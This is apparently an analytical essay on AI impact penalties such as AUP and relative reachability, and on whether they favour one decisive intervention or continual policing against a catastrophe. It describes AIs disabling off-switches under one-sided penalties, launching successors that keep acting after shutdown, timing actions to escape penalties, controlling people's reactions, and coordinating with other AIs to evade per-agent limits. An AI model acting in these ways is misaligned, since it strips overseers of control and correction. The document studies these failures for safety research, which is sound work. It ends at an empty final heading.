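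With a budget of 80 units, the decisive intervention carries a penalty of 60/80, or 0.75, and the AI will carry it out if that raises the chance of success by more than 75 percentage points. The penalty for a hundred periods of policing is 1.25, which is too high. With a budget of 50, the penalty for the decisive intervention is 1.2, so the AI will never choose it. The penalty for a hundred periods of policing is 2, so the AI won't choose that either unless the budget renews.

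Turner's design renews the budget. The AI plans within a fixed stretch of time, which he calls an epoch, and its accumulated penalty resets to zero when a new one begins. With a budget of 50 and an epoch of 40 periods, policing uses 0.8 of the budget in each epoch. The AI can continue policing indefinitely if it gains enough from it, but it can never make the decisive intervention, because the penalty for that exceeds the budget of any single epoch.

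How much this matters depends on the length of the epoch. Turner suggests making it much longer than the time over which people want the AI to plan, such as a hundred years. If the periods in the example are months, the watch would end long before the budget was first renewed. An AI like Goertzel's Nanny, which would serve for two centuries, would get a second full budget halfway through. Mohammadi's budgets for software agents also refill after a set time, and he notes that short windows limit bursts of activity while longer ones limit campaigns. A short epoch would do little to restrain policing because policing is a campaign.

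Renewing the budget each epoch also lets the total impact grow without limit. An AI that stays within its budget every time could, after enough epochs, change the world more than any single forbidden act would have. In *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, Turner finds it unclear how limiting impact would keep people from "gradually drifting off the rails".

A budget can also set a strict limit on impact instead of a penalty. In later work Turner compares an AI that picks the most successful plan with an impact below some number R and an AI that maximizes u − impact/R. Suppose, unlike before, that the decisive intervention succeeds 90 percent of the time and policing 95 percent. Once R reaches 100, both plans are within the limit, so the first AI chooses policing because it succeeds more often. For the second AI, policing adds 5 percentage points of success but also 40 units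 of impact, so this AI prefers policing only when R is above 800. For any R between about 67 and 800, it chooses the decisive intervention.

### Penalties the AI has already paid

The formula for scoring plans has a gap because it counts only future steps and ignores penalties already incurred. Turner illustrates this with a button. The AI expects each press to add 0.5 to its task score and incur a penalty of 0.1. It would never plan to press the button more than five times, because the penalties would then outweigh the gain. But if the first press achieves nothing, the AI makes a new plan in which the first penalty no longer counts, so it again expects a press to gain 0.5 for a penalty of 0.1. If the presses keep failing, the AI will press the button indefinitely.

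The same could easily happen with policing. Each blocked shipment adds only a small penalty, the danger returns, and blocking the next one looks worthwhile again. An AI that scored only future steps could keep policing for centuries with a tiny impact allowance, without ever planning to.

Turner's fix is to subtract all the penalties since the start of the epoch from the value of any plan, except a plan to do nothing from now on. After five failed presses, a sixth would bring an expected gain of 0.5 and a total penalty of 0.6, so the AI doesn't press the button again.

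The fix stops endless pressing, but it could also make an AI abandon a watch that it had good reason to finish. Turner does not work through such a case. Suppose a policing watch lasts 100 periods, each of which adds 0.01 to the task score, and the budget is 200 units, so that the penalty for the whole watch is 0.5. At the start, the best plan is to keep watch to the end, for a score of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. After 51 periods, the AI has already earned 0.51 and can keep all of it by doing nothing. Continuing to the end would still give it only 0.5, because the earlier penalties count again as soon as it acts, so it stops with 49 periods left.

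This would not happen if success were all or nothing. If a single gap in the watch allowed the catastrophe, stopping would leave the AI with 0, while continuing would still give it 0.5. It also would not affect a decisive intervention that took one step, because the AI would have no later point at which to reconsider. But when the benefit of a watch builds up gradually, the memory of past penalties makes each further step harder to justify, until the epoch ends and the AI starts again with no past penalties.

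That clean record gives the AI a reason to time its actions. Turner points out that as the end of an epoch approaches, the penalty captures less and less of an action's long-term effect. The AI might therefore delay a large intervention until the last moment, when most of the consequences would fall outside the calculation. He considers having operators commit to switching off any AI that begins to act after doing nothing for a long time. That might work for an AI with an ordinary job, but one guarding against threats could be idle for years before it finds one and has to act.

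### Which features favor which course

Under AUP, much depends on whether the decisive intervention fits within one epoch's budget. If it doesn't, the AI can only choose between policing and doing nothing. If it does, the plain sum of penalties will usually favor it over prolonged policing, especially if the policing involves repeatedly gaining and giving up temporary powers.

Other penalties favor policing if they grow faster than the size of an action, or set a limit on each action. Designers are likely to choose these features because they fear one enormous mistake. Heavy discounting and frequent renewal of the budget also favor policing, since they make its later years count for little. A penalty that counts lasting changes again in every period does too, as long as the effects of policing fade.

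Penalties that keep a running total or carry earlier penalties forward favor one decisive intervention if the period they cover is long enough, because they stop an AI from getting around its limits in small steps. A minimum penalty for every action, however slight, has the same effect, as does a cap on the penalty that large and small actions both reach.

Cautious designers would probably want to limit each action as well as the total. In the example, a limit of 5 per action and 80 overall would rule out the decisive intervention and let the AI keep watch for only 80 periods, leaving the last 20 unguarded.

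## Why keeping watch can be penalized at every step

The 100 units of policing in the last example cover only what the AI itself does to the world, not the catastrophe that the policing prevents. Some penalties also count the prevented catastrophe, so a step that looks small, such as blocking one shipment of chips, can incur as large a penalty as the disaster it averts.

People debating AUP online raised this problem with the example of an AI driving a car on a highway, where the car crashes if the AI does nothing. AUP compares what the AI could achieve after steering with what it could achieve after doing nothing, which is much less because the car would be wrecked. AUP therefore measures an uneventful drive as a long series of large impacts.

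Victoria Krakovna traced the problem to AUP's equal treatment of gains and losses, which gives the AI the same penalty for preventing an event as for causing it. She had once believed that a measure must distinguish preventing from causing to avoid offsetting. She came to think that the stepwise baseline avoids offsetting without that distinction, but she still considered the equal penalty a bad property, especially when the event is irreversible. Turner conceded that ordinary AUP is too harsh on normal driving.

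Like a guard, a driver prevents the same event, a crash, over and over until the trip ends. An AI that watches the world's laboratories is in the same position if a lapse at any moment would let someone build a catastrophic AI.

### Paying for one catastrophe a hundred times

In the earlier example, the decisive intervention changes the world by 60 units, and policing changes it by 1 unit in each of 100 periods. Suppose also that the catastrophe would change the world by 50 units and would happen in any period when the AI did nothing. These numbers are invented, and a real catastrophe would be far larger.

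With the stepwise baseline, each period's comparison starts from a world where the catastrophe has not happened yet. Policing therefore adds 50 to the penalty each period, for a total of 5,000, on top of the 100 for the interventions themselves. The decisive intervention adds 60 for the act and up to 50 for the catastrophe, for a total of at most 110. The danger is then over, and the AI incurs no further penalty by staying idle.

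The totals change if the penalty looks further ahead or uses a different baseline.

| How the penalty counts the averted catastrophe | Decisive intervention | Continual policing |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 60 | 100 |
| In full, at each step that averts it (stepwise baseline) | 110 | 5,100 |
| In every period in which the world is still safe (fixed baseline, if the effects of policing fade at once) | 11,000 | 5,100 |
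| As a weighted average over the whole future, with a discount factor of 0.99 (stepwise baseline, if the effects of policing fade at once) | 110 | 51 |

The fixed baseline is the world where the AI never acted, and in that world the catastrophe has already happened. The real world differs from it by 50 units in every period, however the AI prevented the catastrophe, so both courses incur the extra 5,000. The decisive intervention has the larger total because its own 60 units also count in every period.

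The last row uses the average that Krakovna and colleagues apply to delayed effects. Suppose the AI blocks a shipment this month and then never acts again. The catastrophe happens a month later than it would have. The future is otherwise equally ruined with or without the block, so the delay adds only 0.5 to the penalty. A hundred such delays add 50, the same as the decisive intervention, which prevents the catastrophe for good and so counts in full.

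So policing incurs the huge penalty only if the AI compares states of the world immediately after each step. The 2018 version of AUP can include that comparison to catch temporary gains in power. Designers who want to stop an AI from briefly seizing a laboratory's computers may therefore also heavily penalize it for guarding anything.

The penalty also falls if a single lapse is usually harmless. For example, if building a dangerous AI takes a year, missing one month will rarely matter. If only one lapse in a hundred would be fatal, the expected difference is 0.5 in each period and the total penalty for keeping watch is 150, which is still more than 110. The lower penalty gives the AI a reason to intervene early in a project, when missing a month would still rarely matter.

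### Larger dangers, less protection

Krakovna also pointed out that, perversely, the penalty for steering rises with the number of people the AI saves by avoiding a crash. If the reward for reaching the destination stays fixed and there are enough people at the side of the road, the penalty outweighs the reward.

Suppose the road has one dangerous bend, and steering through it earns a reward of 40 minus a penalty equal to the impact of the crash it prevents. If the crash would have a measured impact of 10, steering scores 40 − 10 = 30 and letting go scores 0, so the AI steers. If the crash would have a measured impact of 50, steering scores 40 − 50 = −10, so the AI lets the more serious crash happen.

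A longer road raises the penalty for steering, just as a worse crash does. With five bends and a possible crash of size 10 at each, steering all the way incurs a total penalty of 50, so the AI again does better by letting go. An AI guarding against a disaster faces both problems, since the disaster is enormous and the watch may never end.

The decisive intervention is penalized too. In the second row of the table, the AI carries it out if success is worth more than 110 units and does nothing if success is worth less. It never chooses policing, because policing incurs a larger penalty for the same success. But a reward large enough to justify preventing a catastrophe could also justify side effects of about the same size.

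Another participant in the debate applied the argument to an AI that only warns people about natural disasters. If a warning would lead people to avert a disaster, even that warning counts as having the disaster's full impact. A penalty loose enough to allow the warning would then also allow the AI to cause a disaster.

Turner had already said that a low-impact agent should not be the one to save humanity from natural disasters, and that people would do better to have it advise them on designing something that could. In reply to the point about warnings, he said he expected AUP to let an AI prevent disasters that would not disable the AI itself. He meant local, remote disasters that would barely affect what the AI could do. A hostile superintelligence would presumably disable the AI keeping watch along with everyone else, so preventing it would be penalized in full.

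He also thought that people's power to switch the AI off would make causing harm worse for the AI than preventing it. He said that for this to work in disaster prevention, people would have to shut the AI off only if it caused a disaster, and leave it on if it failed to prevent one. That rule is sensible for most AIs, but it would give an AI guarding against disasters no reason to stay alert.

### Counting only losses

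An obvious remedy is to stop penalizing gains. A symmetric penalty, such as AUP's, counts any change in what the AI can do, while a one-sided penalty counts only losses. Relative reachability, proposed by Krakovna and colleagues, is one-sided in its original form. It measures the average reduction in how easily the agent could reach each possible state of the world. Steering a car away from a crash keeps states within reach, so it incurs no penalty.

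But the one-sided version gives up some protection against an AI that resists shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small world where the agent could disable its off-switch to keep the episode from ending before it reached its goal. With the fixed inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch under the one-sided versions of relative reachability and AUP's measure, but not under the symmetric versions. A switched-off agent can't reach anything, so staying on counts as a gain, and a one-sided penalty ignores gains.

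Krakovna had noted earlier that the right behavior in this test is ambiguous. The switch might be a signal from a supervisor, which the agent should respect, or an obstacle, which it should remove, and the agent can't tell which from its environment. An AI that policed laboratories would face both cases, since both its operators and the people it policed might try to switch it off.

A one-sided penalty also permits too much while the danger lasts. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash. The AI incurs no penalty for spilling coffee, because a crash would have spilled it anyway. If the default is a catastrophe that would leave the AI unable to do anything, the AI could wreck a city without penalty, since the wrecked city is still better than the default (they do not take the example this far). A symmetric penalty would be even worse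 in this respect, because wrecking the city would bring the world closer to the default and might lower the AI's penalty.

This affects policing more than a decisive intervention, because an AI on watch keeps the exemption for as long as the watch continues. Once an AI has ended the danger, doing nothing is harmless again, so any further damage counts toward the penalty.

### A better default than doing nothing

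Krakovna and colleagues suggest replacing the null action with a safer default, such as following the road, but it is hard to define a default that works for every task. Krakovna said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that even "doing nothing" is poorly defined in the real world, although toy environments usually have a null action built in.

In the comments under Vika's post on baselines, Turner suggests training a simpler policy and using its behavior as the default at each step. For a car, this might be a dull but competent driver. The penalty would measure how far the AI's driving differs from ordinary driving, so steering around a bend would incur no penalty.

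The same change could reverse the result for a guard, though Turner does not discuss guards. If the default is a routine watch of regular inspections and blocked shipments, the AI can police indefinitely without penalty, while disabling every chip factory incurs a penalty of at least 60. If the default is to do nothing, the table's second row applies, and policing is a much worse choice than disabling the factories. The designers' choice of default would therefore determine which option the penalty favors. Choosing the routine watch would also exempt any harm that the routine itself does, just as the car's crash exempted the spilled coffee.

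Someone else in that discussion proposed comparing each action with the present state of the world instead. Killing a pedestrian changes the present more than braking does, so the AI should brake. Turner likes this idea and often returns to it, but he thinks it would make an AI strongly resist shutdown. The AI is already running and able to avoid being shut down, so letting people switch it off would count as a very large change.

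### Starting where nothing can go wrong

Krakovna also warned that designers might not be able to predict when an AI would get into a situation where doing nothing was irreversible or otherwise bad. Turner answered that they could start the AI somewhere harmless, such as a laboratory where it can do nothing without hurting anyone, and then raise its budget slowly. He thought designers could probably arrange any particular environment so that this worked. (He had also suggested starting a self-driving car for the whole trip with a single action, which brings difficulties of its own.)

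Starting an AI from a harmless state works better for driving a car than for guarding against a catastrophe. A parked car endangers nobody, so there is no crash to prevent until the AI drives it. But the catastrophe will happen if nobody switches the guard on, so a guard has no harmless state to start from.

An impact penalty may not give the AI a reason to prevent a danger it created, even if the situation was harmless at the start. In an example from Vika's post, an AI accelerates along a straight road toward a red light and a pedestrian, and the car then keeps a constant speed unless the AI intervenes. If the AI has to predict the results of doing nothing, it incurs the penalty for the pedestrian's death when it accelerates, whether or not it later stops. By the time it reaches the light, hitting the pedestrian is the default, so driving on adds no penalty, while stopping probably does.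 With the fixed baseline, the AI would have a reason to stop, because the pedestrian is alive in the world where the AI never set off.

An AI guard could end up in a similar position if governments dismissed their own inspectors once it took over their work. It would incur a penalty at the start for everything that might happen if it later stopped watching, and a lapse after that would add no further penalty.

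### Vases and sushi on a conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues tested some of these incentives in gridworlds, small simulated environments where an agent moves one square at a time. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. For each type of penalty, they tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that did best on a score hidden from the agent, which was 1 for the desired behavior and 0 for the undesired behavior.

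In the test closest to a prevention task, a conveyor belt carries a vase toward the end of the belt, where the vase will break. The agent earns 50 points for removing the vase from the belt. Each episode runs for 20 steps, and the agent loses no points for moving. An agent with no impact penalty scored 0.98.

| Penalty | Fixed inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, symmetric | Puts the vase back | Leaves it safe |
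| Relative reachability, one-sided, with discounting | Puts the vase back | Leaves it safe |
| Relative reachability, one-sided, without discounting | Leaves it safe | Leaves it safe |
| AUP's measure, symmetric | Puts the vase back | Leaves it safe |
| AUP's measure, one-sided | Sometimes leaves it safe | Leaves it safe |

The agents that put the vase back were offsetting. They had already collected the reward, and leaving the vase safe would have added to their penalty at every step. A smaller penalty weight could not fix this, because moving carried no penalty of its own, so even a slight penalty for the safe vase made it worthwhile to return it to the belt.

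Without discounting, one-sided relative reachability penalizes only irreversible losses. The agent could always put the vase back, so taking it off the belt incurred no penalty and there was nothing to offset. A guard with this measure could make any number of reversible interventions without penalty, but permanently disabling factories would still incur one unless the default was just as bad. Krakovna and colleagues suspect that incomplete learning caused the mixed result for the one-sided version of AUP's measure.

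The stepwise baseline did well in this test, but the agent had to rescue the vase only once. After that, the vase was safe unless the agent endangered it again. A long watch is like having the vase return to the belt every month, and the AI may incur the penalty for each rescue.

Vika's post proposes two ways to keep the fixed baseline and still discourage the agent from undoing its work. One is to reward the agent at every step while the vase is intact, instead of once for the rescue, so that it loses reward by putting the vase back. The other is to restart the baseline from the current state whenever the agent earns a reward. After a decisive intervention, the restarted baseline would include the safer world, so the AI would gain nothing by undoing its work. But if the AI earned a reward for each month of policing, the baseline would restart every month with the catastrophe still ahead,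 and the repeated penalty would return.

The baseline can also be the state of the world at the start. All the penalties passed the vase test with this baseline, because the vase was intact at the start. This baseline looks ideal for a guard, because the AI would incur the penalty for letting the catastrophe happen and not for preventing it.

The same baseline did badly in the sushi test, where the belt carries a dish to a hungry person and the agent has an unrelated goal that it can reach just as quickly without touching the dish. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the starting state as the baseline, relative reachability and AUP's measure both led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, for a score of 0. Eating the sushi would have removed options that existed at the start, and the penalty applied whether the agent or someone else made the change. A guard with this baseline would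 have a reason to prevent harmless acts like eating as well as catastrophes.

An agent penalized using one simpler measure did not interfere with the sushi, but Krakovna tells AXRP that this was an artifact. The agent could not return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and did not affect its choices.

### Plans that a lapse would ruin

Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018) describes a gridworld called Beware of Dog, in which the agent has to reach its goal without running over a dog. An agent could easily cross when the dog was elsewhere, but the AUP agent held back until near the end of its plan.

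AUP evaluates each step as if the agent would then stop acting, so it penalizes stepping into the dog's path, where a stopped agent would be in the way when the dog arrived. Near the end of the plan, the agent could enter the path and wait out the remaining time without incurring that penalty.

Turner reports that someone predicted something like this early in the method's development, namely that AUP agents would not commit to plans "during which lapses in action would be impactful", even if the complete plan had little impact. Guard duty fits this description well, because one lapse could end the world even though a successful watch may leave it much as it was.

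Turner sees this as partly a virtue. He wants a measure to penalize plans that would have a high impact if someone disabled the agent halfway through, because people may need to disable it. He asks whether juggling bombs should count as low impact just because the juggler is good. A strict version of this rule would prevent an AI from becoming something people can't safely switch off, but it would also rule out jobs where they need it to stay on.

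The prediction applies more fully to some guards than to others. The AUP agent endangered the dog by stepping into its path, whereas a guard may be protecting against a danger that already existed. If the catastrophe would happen without a guard, one that starts and then stops leaves the world no worse than if it had never started. It still incurs the penalty for each disaster it averts, but not for making people depend on it. If other guards have stood down because of it, the prediction applies in full.

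A decisive intervention avoids the problem only if it is quick or if people can safely stop it at any stage. For example, disabling half the world's chip factories and then stopping might start a war without ending the danger. *Towards a New Impact Measure* lists a related open problem: some plans with little overall impact begin with high-impact steps. An AI may have to change such a plan in awkward ways to carry it out under AUP.

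An AI could also put off its watch until little of the planning period remained, like the agent in Beware of Dog, which would make it useless as a guard. This behavior depends on comparing long stretches of inaction. Turner notes that an approximation of AUP that learns by trial and error can compare the results of waiting for only one step, so an AI trained this way might not avoid lapses as one using the full method would.

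Burning Building, another of Turner's gridworlds, tests whether an agent breaks things only when an emergency, in this case a fire, justifies the damage. This is closer to guard work than carrying a box past a vase, but it involves a single emergency rather than a long series. Turner regards the gridworld results as support for AUP's basic premises. He also reports the criticism that they are like demonstrating a supposedly universal intelligence by having it learn tic-tac-toe.

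### An experiment that would compare the two courses

None of these tests lets an agent choose between ending a danger once and holding it off repeatedly. Such a test would be worth running even though many of the results can be worked out on paper. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Krakovna for AXRP, told her he had been "totally wrong" about how relative reachability behaves in one of his own examples because he had missed part of the definition. Both find that running code catches such mistakes.

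A modified conveyor belt would be enough to compare one decisive intervention with continual small ones. The belt carries a vase toward the edge and sushi toward a row of diners. The agent can repeatedly push the vase back a few squares, which delays the fall but does not prevent it, or it can smash the motor, which saves the vase permanently but stops the sushi from reaching the diners. The agent earns a small reward at every step while the vase is intact, so it gains nothing by collecting a reward and then undoing the rescue.

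The researchers would run episodes of 20, 100 and 500 steps with each baseline, using both symmetric and one-sided penalties. They would also compare penalties calculated only from the next moment with penalties averaged over the future. If the arithmetic above is right, a symmetric next-moment penalty with the stepwise baseline should lead the agent to smash the motor in long episodes. Averaging over the future should make the agent more likely to keep pushing the vase.

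The grid's layout would matter too. In one version, a wall would keep the agent from reaching the vase until the last square, so missing a single turn would break it. In another, the agent could push the vase much earlier. If a symmetric penalty is high for policing mainly when a lapse would immediately break the vase, the agent should smash the motor more often with the wall.

To test Krakovna's perverse result, the researchers could put more vases on the belt without raising the reward. At some point the agent should stop protecting them. The researchers would need to report what the agent does at every penalty weight, because reporting only the best-scoring weight could hide that point.

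Finally, they could switch the agent off for a few steps at random and count how many vases break, first when it has been pushing them back and then when it has smashed the motor. If its training included these interruptions, its choice between pushing and smashing would also show whether it avoids plans that only work if it never misses a step.

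## When one action sets many others going

AUP penalizes an AI driver repeatedly for preventing the same crash. Turner suggested that the AI could avoid this by building a self-driving car and starting it with a single action. The car would then keep driving if the AI did nothing, so the AI would incur no penalty for the rest of the trip.

An AI guarding against a catastrophe could similarly set up a system that polices the world's laboratories, and then stop. The AI would have made one decisive intervention, but everyone else would live under continual policing.

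The invented numbers from the earlier examples show how much the AI could gain. Policing changes the world by 1 unit in each of 100 periods, disabling the chip factories changes it by 60, and the catastrophe would change it by 50. Suppose that launching the system changes the world by 5 units, and that the system then makes the same hundred interventions. With a stepwise baseline that counts the averted catastrophe in full at each step, the totals are:

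| What the AI does | Total penalty |
|---|---|
| Polices the laboratories itself | 5,100 |
| Disables the factories | 110 |
| Launches the system, if the penalty counts what the system does later | 155 |
| Launches the system, if the penalty ignores what the system does later | 55 |

An AI that launches the system is penalized for preventing the catastrophe only once, because from then on the world stays safe even if the AI does nothing. Handing the job to the system therefore cuts the penalty by at least 97 percent, even though the laboratories are treated the same way. If the penalty excludes the system's later work, launching it also scores better than disabling the factories.

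### One penalty for a whole trip

Krakovna called the self-driving car example clever but saw several problems with it. A penalty on each turn of the wheel helps an AI learn which turn caused a problem. If the whole trip counts as one action, the AI gets a single penalty and has a harder time working out which part of its behavior led to the result, a task known as credit assignment.

Turner did not think this was too bad. He considered driving someone somewhere in the normal way to be one kind of action, and he thought ordinary AUP penalized it too harshly. He was inclined to think that large actions are not a problem in general, because of how AUP calculates its unit of impact, but he said the question deserved more thought.

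Credit assignment would be much harder for a protector than for a driver. A single penalty for decades of enforcement would cover both a blocked shipment that prevented a disaster and a raid on a harmless laboratory, so neither the AI nor its operators could use it to tell which kind of intervention to drop.

Krakovna also pointed out that launching the car changes the baseline. Ordinary AUP makes a fresh comparison at each step, so both sides of the comparison include whatever other people have done in the meantime. If the only comparison is made at the launch, the baseline is in effect fixed from that moment, and the AI is penalized for how people react to the car. Researchers call this problem "clinginess", because an AI that is penalized for other people's choices has a reason to control them.

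People would react to a global enforcement system far more than to a car. Governments might protest, companies might move their laboratories, and some researchers might go into hiding. An AI penalized for these reactions would have a reason to choose a system that nobody notices, or one that keeps people from responding.

Turner replied that intent verification seemed to rule out bad behavior here. *Towards a New Impact Measure* describes this part of his design, which checks whether each action makes the assigned task more achievable than doing nothing would. If it doesn't, the action gets a penalty of 1.01, slightly more than the AI could ever earn from the task. An AI whose task is to drive someone to work would therefore gain nothing by managing the neighbors' opinions of the car. But Turner accepted Rohin Shah's warning that if each flaw in a design is harmless only because some other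 part happens to compensate for it, people should wonder whether the design captures the right idea.

The check also works best on small actions. If "go to the store and buy food" counts as one action, an AI can include a step that doesn't help with the task, and the action as a whole will still pass. "Police the world's laboratories for a century" could include many such steps. For large actions, Turner suggests letting the AI follow roughly the plan it would choose without a penalty, until its impact gets too large. This might be a bad rule for a protector, because it could leave the AI halfway through the most drastic plan available.

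Krakovna's remaining objection concerned situations that designers fail to foresee. Turner's answer, starting the AI somewhere harmless, does not help with a system that has to run unattended, because whoever launches the system must anticipate ways of building dangerous AI that nobody has invented yet. If the AI stays on to update the system, it is again policing continually and may incur the penalty for each correction.

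### Successors and stand-ins

Another participant in the debate drew a more general conclusion from the car, that an AI under AUP might often act by creating a successor to carry out a plan and then do nothing itself. The participant thought it "somewhat unfortunate" that people could not interrupt the successor as easily as the original AI. This would be much worse if the AI were a protector. AUP gives the original AI a reason not to resist shutdown, but the successor might not be under AUP, so the policing could continue after operators switched off the original.

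The two also discussed an AI given the task of creating a new species without having a large impact. Turner thought the AI could design a species that would not spread. The other participant asked what it would do if it could not program the creatures' DNA in advance, and guessed that Turner would have it build a subagent to control their behavior. Turner answered that people probably shouldn't give an AI such a task. But as in a prevention task, the AI could either remove the danger at its source or leave a guard to manage it. If it can build the guard in one step, both options are single actions.

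A penalty might even lead an AI to set up a standing system that nobody asked for. Arbital warns of "stasis incentives", which arise because an AI can lower its measured impact by keeping the rest of the world on the course it would have taken anyway. The AI might spread across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as close as possible to that course. On a smaller scale, it might build a weather-control system to keep its later actions from disturbing the weather. The penalty would then favor one act followed by permanent control of the AI's own side effects.

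In general, then, an AI may be able to escape a penalty with the help of other systems. Turner had once despaired of measuring impact, partly because an AI that is penalized for what others do has a reason to stop them, while one that isn't has a reason to get them to cause the impact for it. He hoped to avoid this dilemma by measuring the AI's own abilities instead of effects on the world.

### A switch for somebody else

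The helper could also be a person. In a discussion of Wei Dai's essay on ways AI safety might succeed, one commenter gave a sample command for a pivotal act: "Give me the ability to shut-down unsafe AI projects for the foreseeable future." The commenter added that the AI should disrupt the current world order as little as possible and interpret the whole command as the speaker intends.

The AI completes this task once the person is able to shut down projects, possibly before anyone has shut one down. By the usual definition, it has made one intervention and stopped. But the ability is useful only if somebody keeps watch and is ready to use it, so the person who gave the command has to do the policing.

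The request for minimal disruption is an impact penalty in ordinary language, but it doesn't specify whether the person's later shutdowns count toward the penalty. If they do, the AI has a reason to supply a weak switch or to discourage the person from pressing it. If they don't, a switch that stops a single computer gets the same penalty as an equally easy-to-build switch that cuts power to a whole city.

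AUP would count the shutdowns only to the extent that they changed what the AI itself could achieve. In a comment on Vika's post, Turner notes that some effects are too distant to register this way. An AI that broke vases on the other side of the planet would lose hardly any options. Giving a person power over distant laboratories might register just as little, unless the person could also use that power on the AI.

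The commenter imagined that highly competent and safety-conscious people would give the command, perhaps as one of a series of pivotal acts. Someone replied that this assumption makes bad judgment less likely, but that the plan would depend on good judgment just as much.

### The door and the vase

An AI may launch a system that turns out to have a harmful flaw. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) use the example of the open door to show that whether the AI would then correct the flaw depends on the baseline. They worked through the example on paper, without training an agent on it.

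In the example, wind from the open door will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. With the stepwise baseline, the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards does not cancel that penalty. With the fixed baseline, the agent can avoid the penalty by closing the door.

This example uses assumed numbers that are not from the paper: a broken vase counts for 10, and the time the agent loses by closing the door counts for 1.

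| Penalty | Cost of leaving the door open | Cost of closing it |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise baseline, counting only losses | 10 | 11 |
| Stepwise baseline, counting gains and losses | 10 | 21 |
| Fixed baseline | 10 or more | 1 |

In the second row, closing the door is worse because saving the vase now counts as a change from the default. The agent receives one penalty for endangering the vase and another for saving it.

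The same would apply to the enforcement system. If the AI expected at launch that the system would sometimes wreck harmless laboratories, it incurred the penalty for that damage then. Fixing the system later would take effort without recovering any of that penalty, and a symmetric penalty would count the fix as further impact. Such an intervention is therefore most dangerous when the AI foresees the harm, accepts the penalty and leaves the system unfixed.

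Turner had defended this feature of AUP in the earlier debate. He argued that if an AI does something bad by mistake, its model of the world was wrong, and he saw no reason to trust an AI using the same model to repair the damage. He thought people should shut the AI down and clean up themselves. The other participant answered that people might take a while to notice the damage. Many mishaps also come from something other than a faulty model, such as an earthquake or an unlucky result of a reasonable action, and then the AI might be well placed to help. Turner's argument is weaker still for a launched system, since shutting down the AI leaves the system running.

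Krakovna and colleagues recommend the fixed baseline, and they build a new method on it. The method gives the agent a bonus for keeping possible future tasks within reach. It imagines two agents pursuing the same goal, one starting from the real world and the other from the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing. If the first would need n steps and the second n′, the bonus for that goal is proportional to

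γ^max(n, n′)

Here γ is the discount factor, and max(n, n′) is the larger of the two step counts. The bonus depends on the slower agent, so the real agent gains nothing by making a goal easier to reach than it would have been by default. If the goal would have been impossible by default, the bonus is zero whatever the agent does. This keeps the agent from taking a diner's sushi to preserve future tasks that involve sushi.

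That rule could be disastrous in a prevention task, though the paper does not consider one. If the default is a catastrophe that ruins the world, nearly every future task is impossible by default, so the AI loses no bonus by doing damage. Unlike the exemption for the spilled coffee, this one would continue after the AI had ended the danger, because the fixed baseline is always the ruined world.

Uncertainty about the catastrophe would complicate this. Krakovna and colleagues describe a visitor who knocks over a vase 10 percent of the time. They want the agent to leave the visitor alone on those occasions and to avoid breaking the vase itself on the others. This requires comparing each outcome with what would have happened on that occasion, which they do not see how to do outside a simulation. Similarly, people might never learn whether a laboratory that an AI shut down would have ended the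 world.

The paper also reports gridworld experiments, none involving a delayed effect like the broken vase. In four of them, the agent had to reach a goal or collect coins without taking sushi from a belt, breaking a vase, or pushing boxes into places it could not move them back from. The table gives the average number of unwanted actions per episode, after training, for agents that calculated the bonus exactly.

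| Bonus | Sushi | Vase | One box | Two boxes and two coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For future tasks, without a baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For future tasks, with the fixed baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the version with the baseline avoided every unwanted action. The exact method ran out of memory with a third box and coin. A version that estimated the bonus with a neural network could handle the larger grid but averaged about one side effect per episode there. These results support the fixed baseline for chores in small, quiet worlds where doing nothing is harmless.

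### Two AIs and an asteroid

Several AIs that each appear to do very little can also have a large effect together. Armstrong and Levinstein arrange this on purpose with two AIs, Alice and Bob. Each supplies one coordinate for the asteroid laser and considers only worlds in which the other is switched off and the laser misses.

The arrangement allows one large effect that people want. It is still supposed to block the effects they fear, such as an AI escaping or hiding something dangerous in its answer, because those would make a difference even if the other AI were switched off.

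This method fails if Alice and Bob are robots that can see each other. Each must assume the other is switched off, so it would have to invent complicated explanations for the other's movements. Armstrong and Levinstein consider having each AI form a general concept of low impact under that assumption, then write a subagent that applies the concept everywhere. But that concept could be "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on". An AI that considers only worlds where the other is off would rate this as harmless. People can see that the concept is contrived, but Armstrong and Levinstein found no easy way to exclude concepts like it.

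Arbital describes a problem, which it credits to Armstrong, where an impact penalty fails to stop two AIs from having a large, unwanted impact. They have the same task and normally share the work, but if either fails to act, the other does the whole job. Each AI reasons that almost exactly the same things would happen if it did nothing, so it measures its own impact as close to zero. Arbital adds that an AI might create such a backup itself in one round of work and benefit from it in the next.

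Suppose the two AIs together change the world by 100 units in each case. What each one measures depends on what it assumes about its partner:

| | Each AI supplies half of the answer | Each AI is the other's backup |
|---|---|---|
| Impact of each AI if its partner is off | 0 | 100 |
| Impact of each AI if its partner is on | 100 | 0 |
| Impact of both, compared with neither | 100 | 100 |

Each assumption about the partner fails in at least one of the two cases. Only the approach in the last row works in both, and it requires designers to treat the two AIs as one.

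Armstrong and Levinstein also warn that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact through their separate decisions. Their remedy is to make each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and what they produce. This might keep the AIs from deliberately working together, but a hundred AIs that each changed the world by 1 unit would still change it by 100 in total. Armstrong and Levinstein call the remedy a patch, and point out that people stop patching an idea when they run out of objections, which may happen before the idea is safe.

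Operators could easily create such a series by accident. If they assigned a new AI to the watch every month, each would start with a full impact budget and no past penalties, as a single AI does when its budget renews. No AI in the series would come near its limit, even if their combined impact far exceeded what the designers would have allowed one AI to have.

### What designers would have to settle

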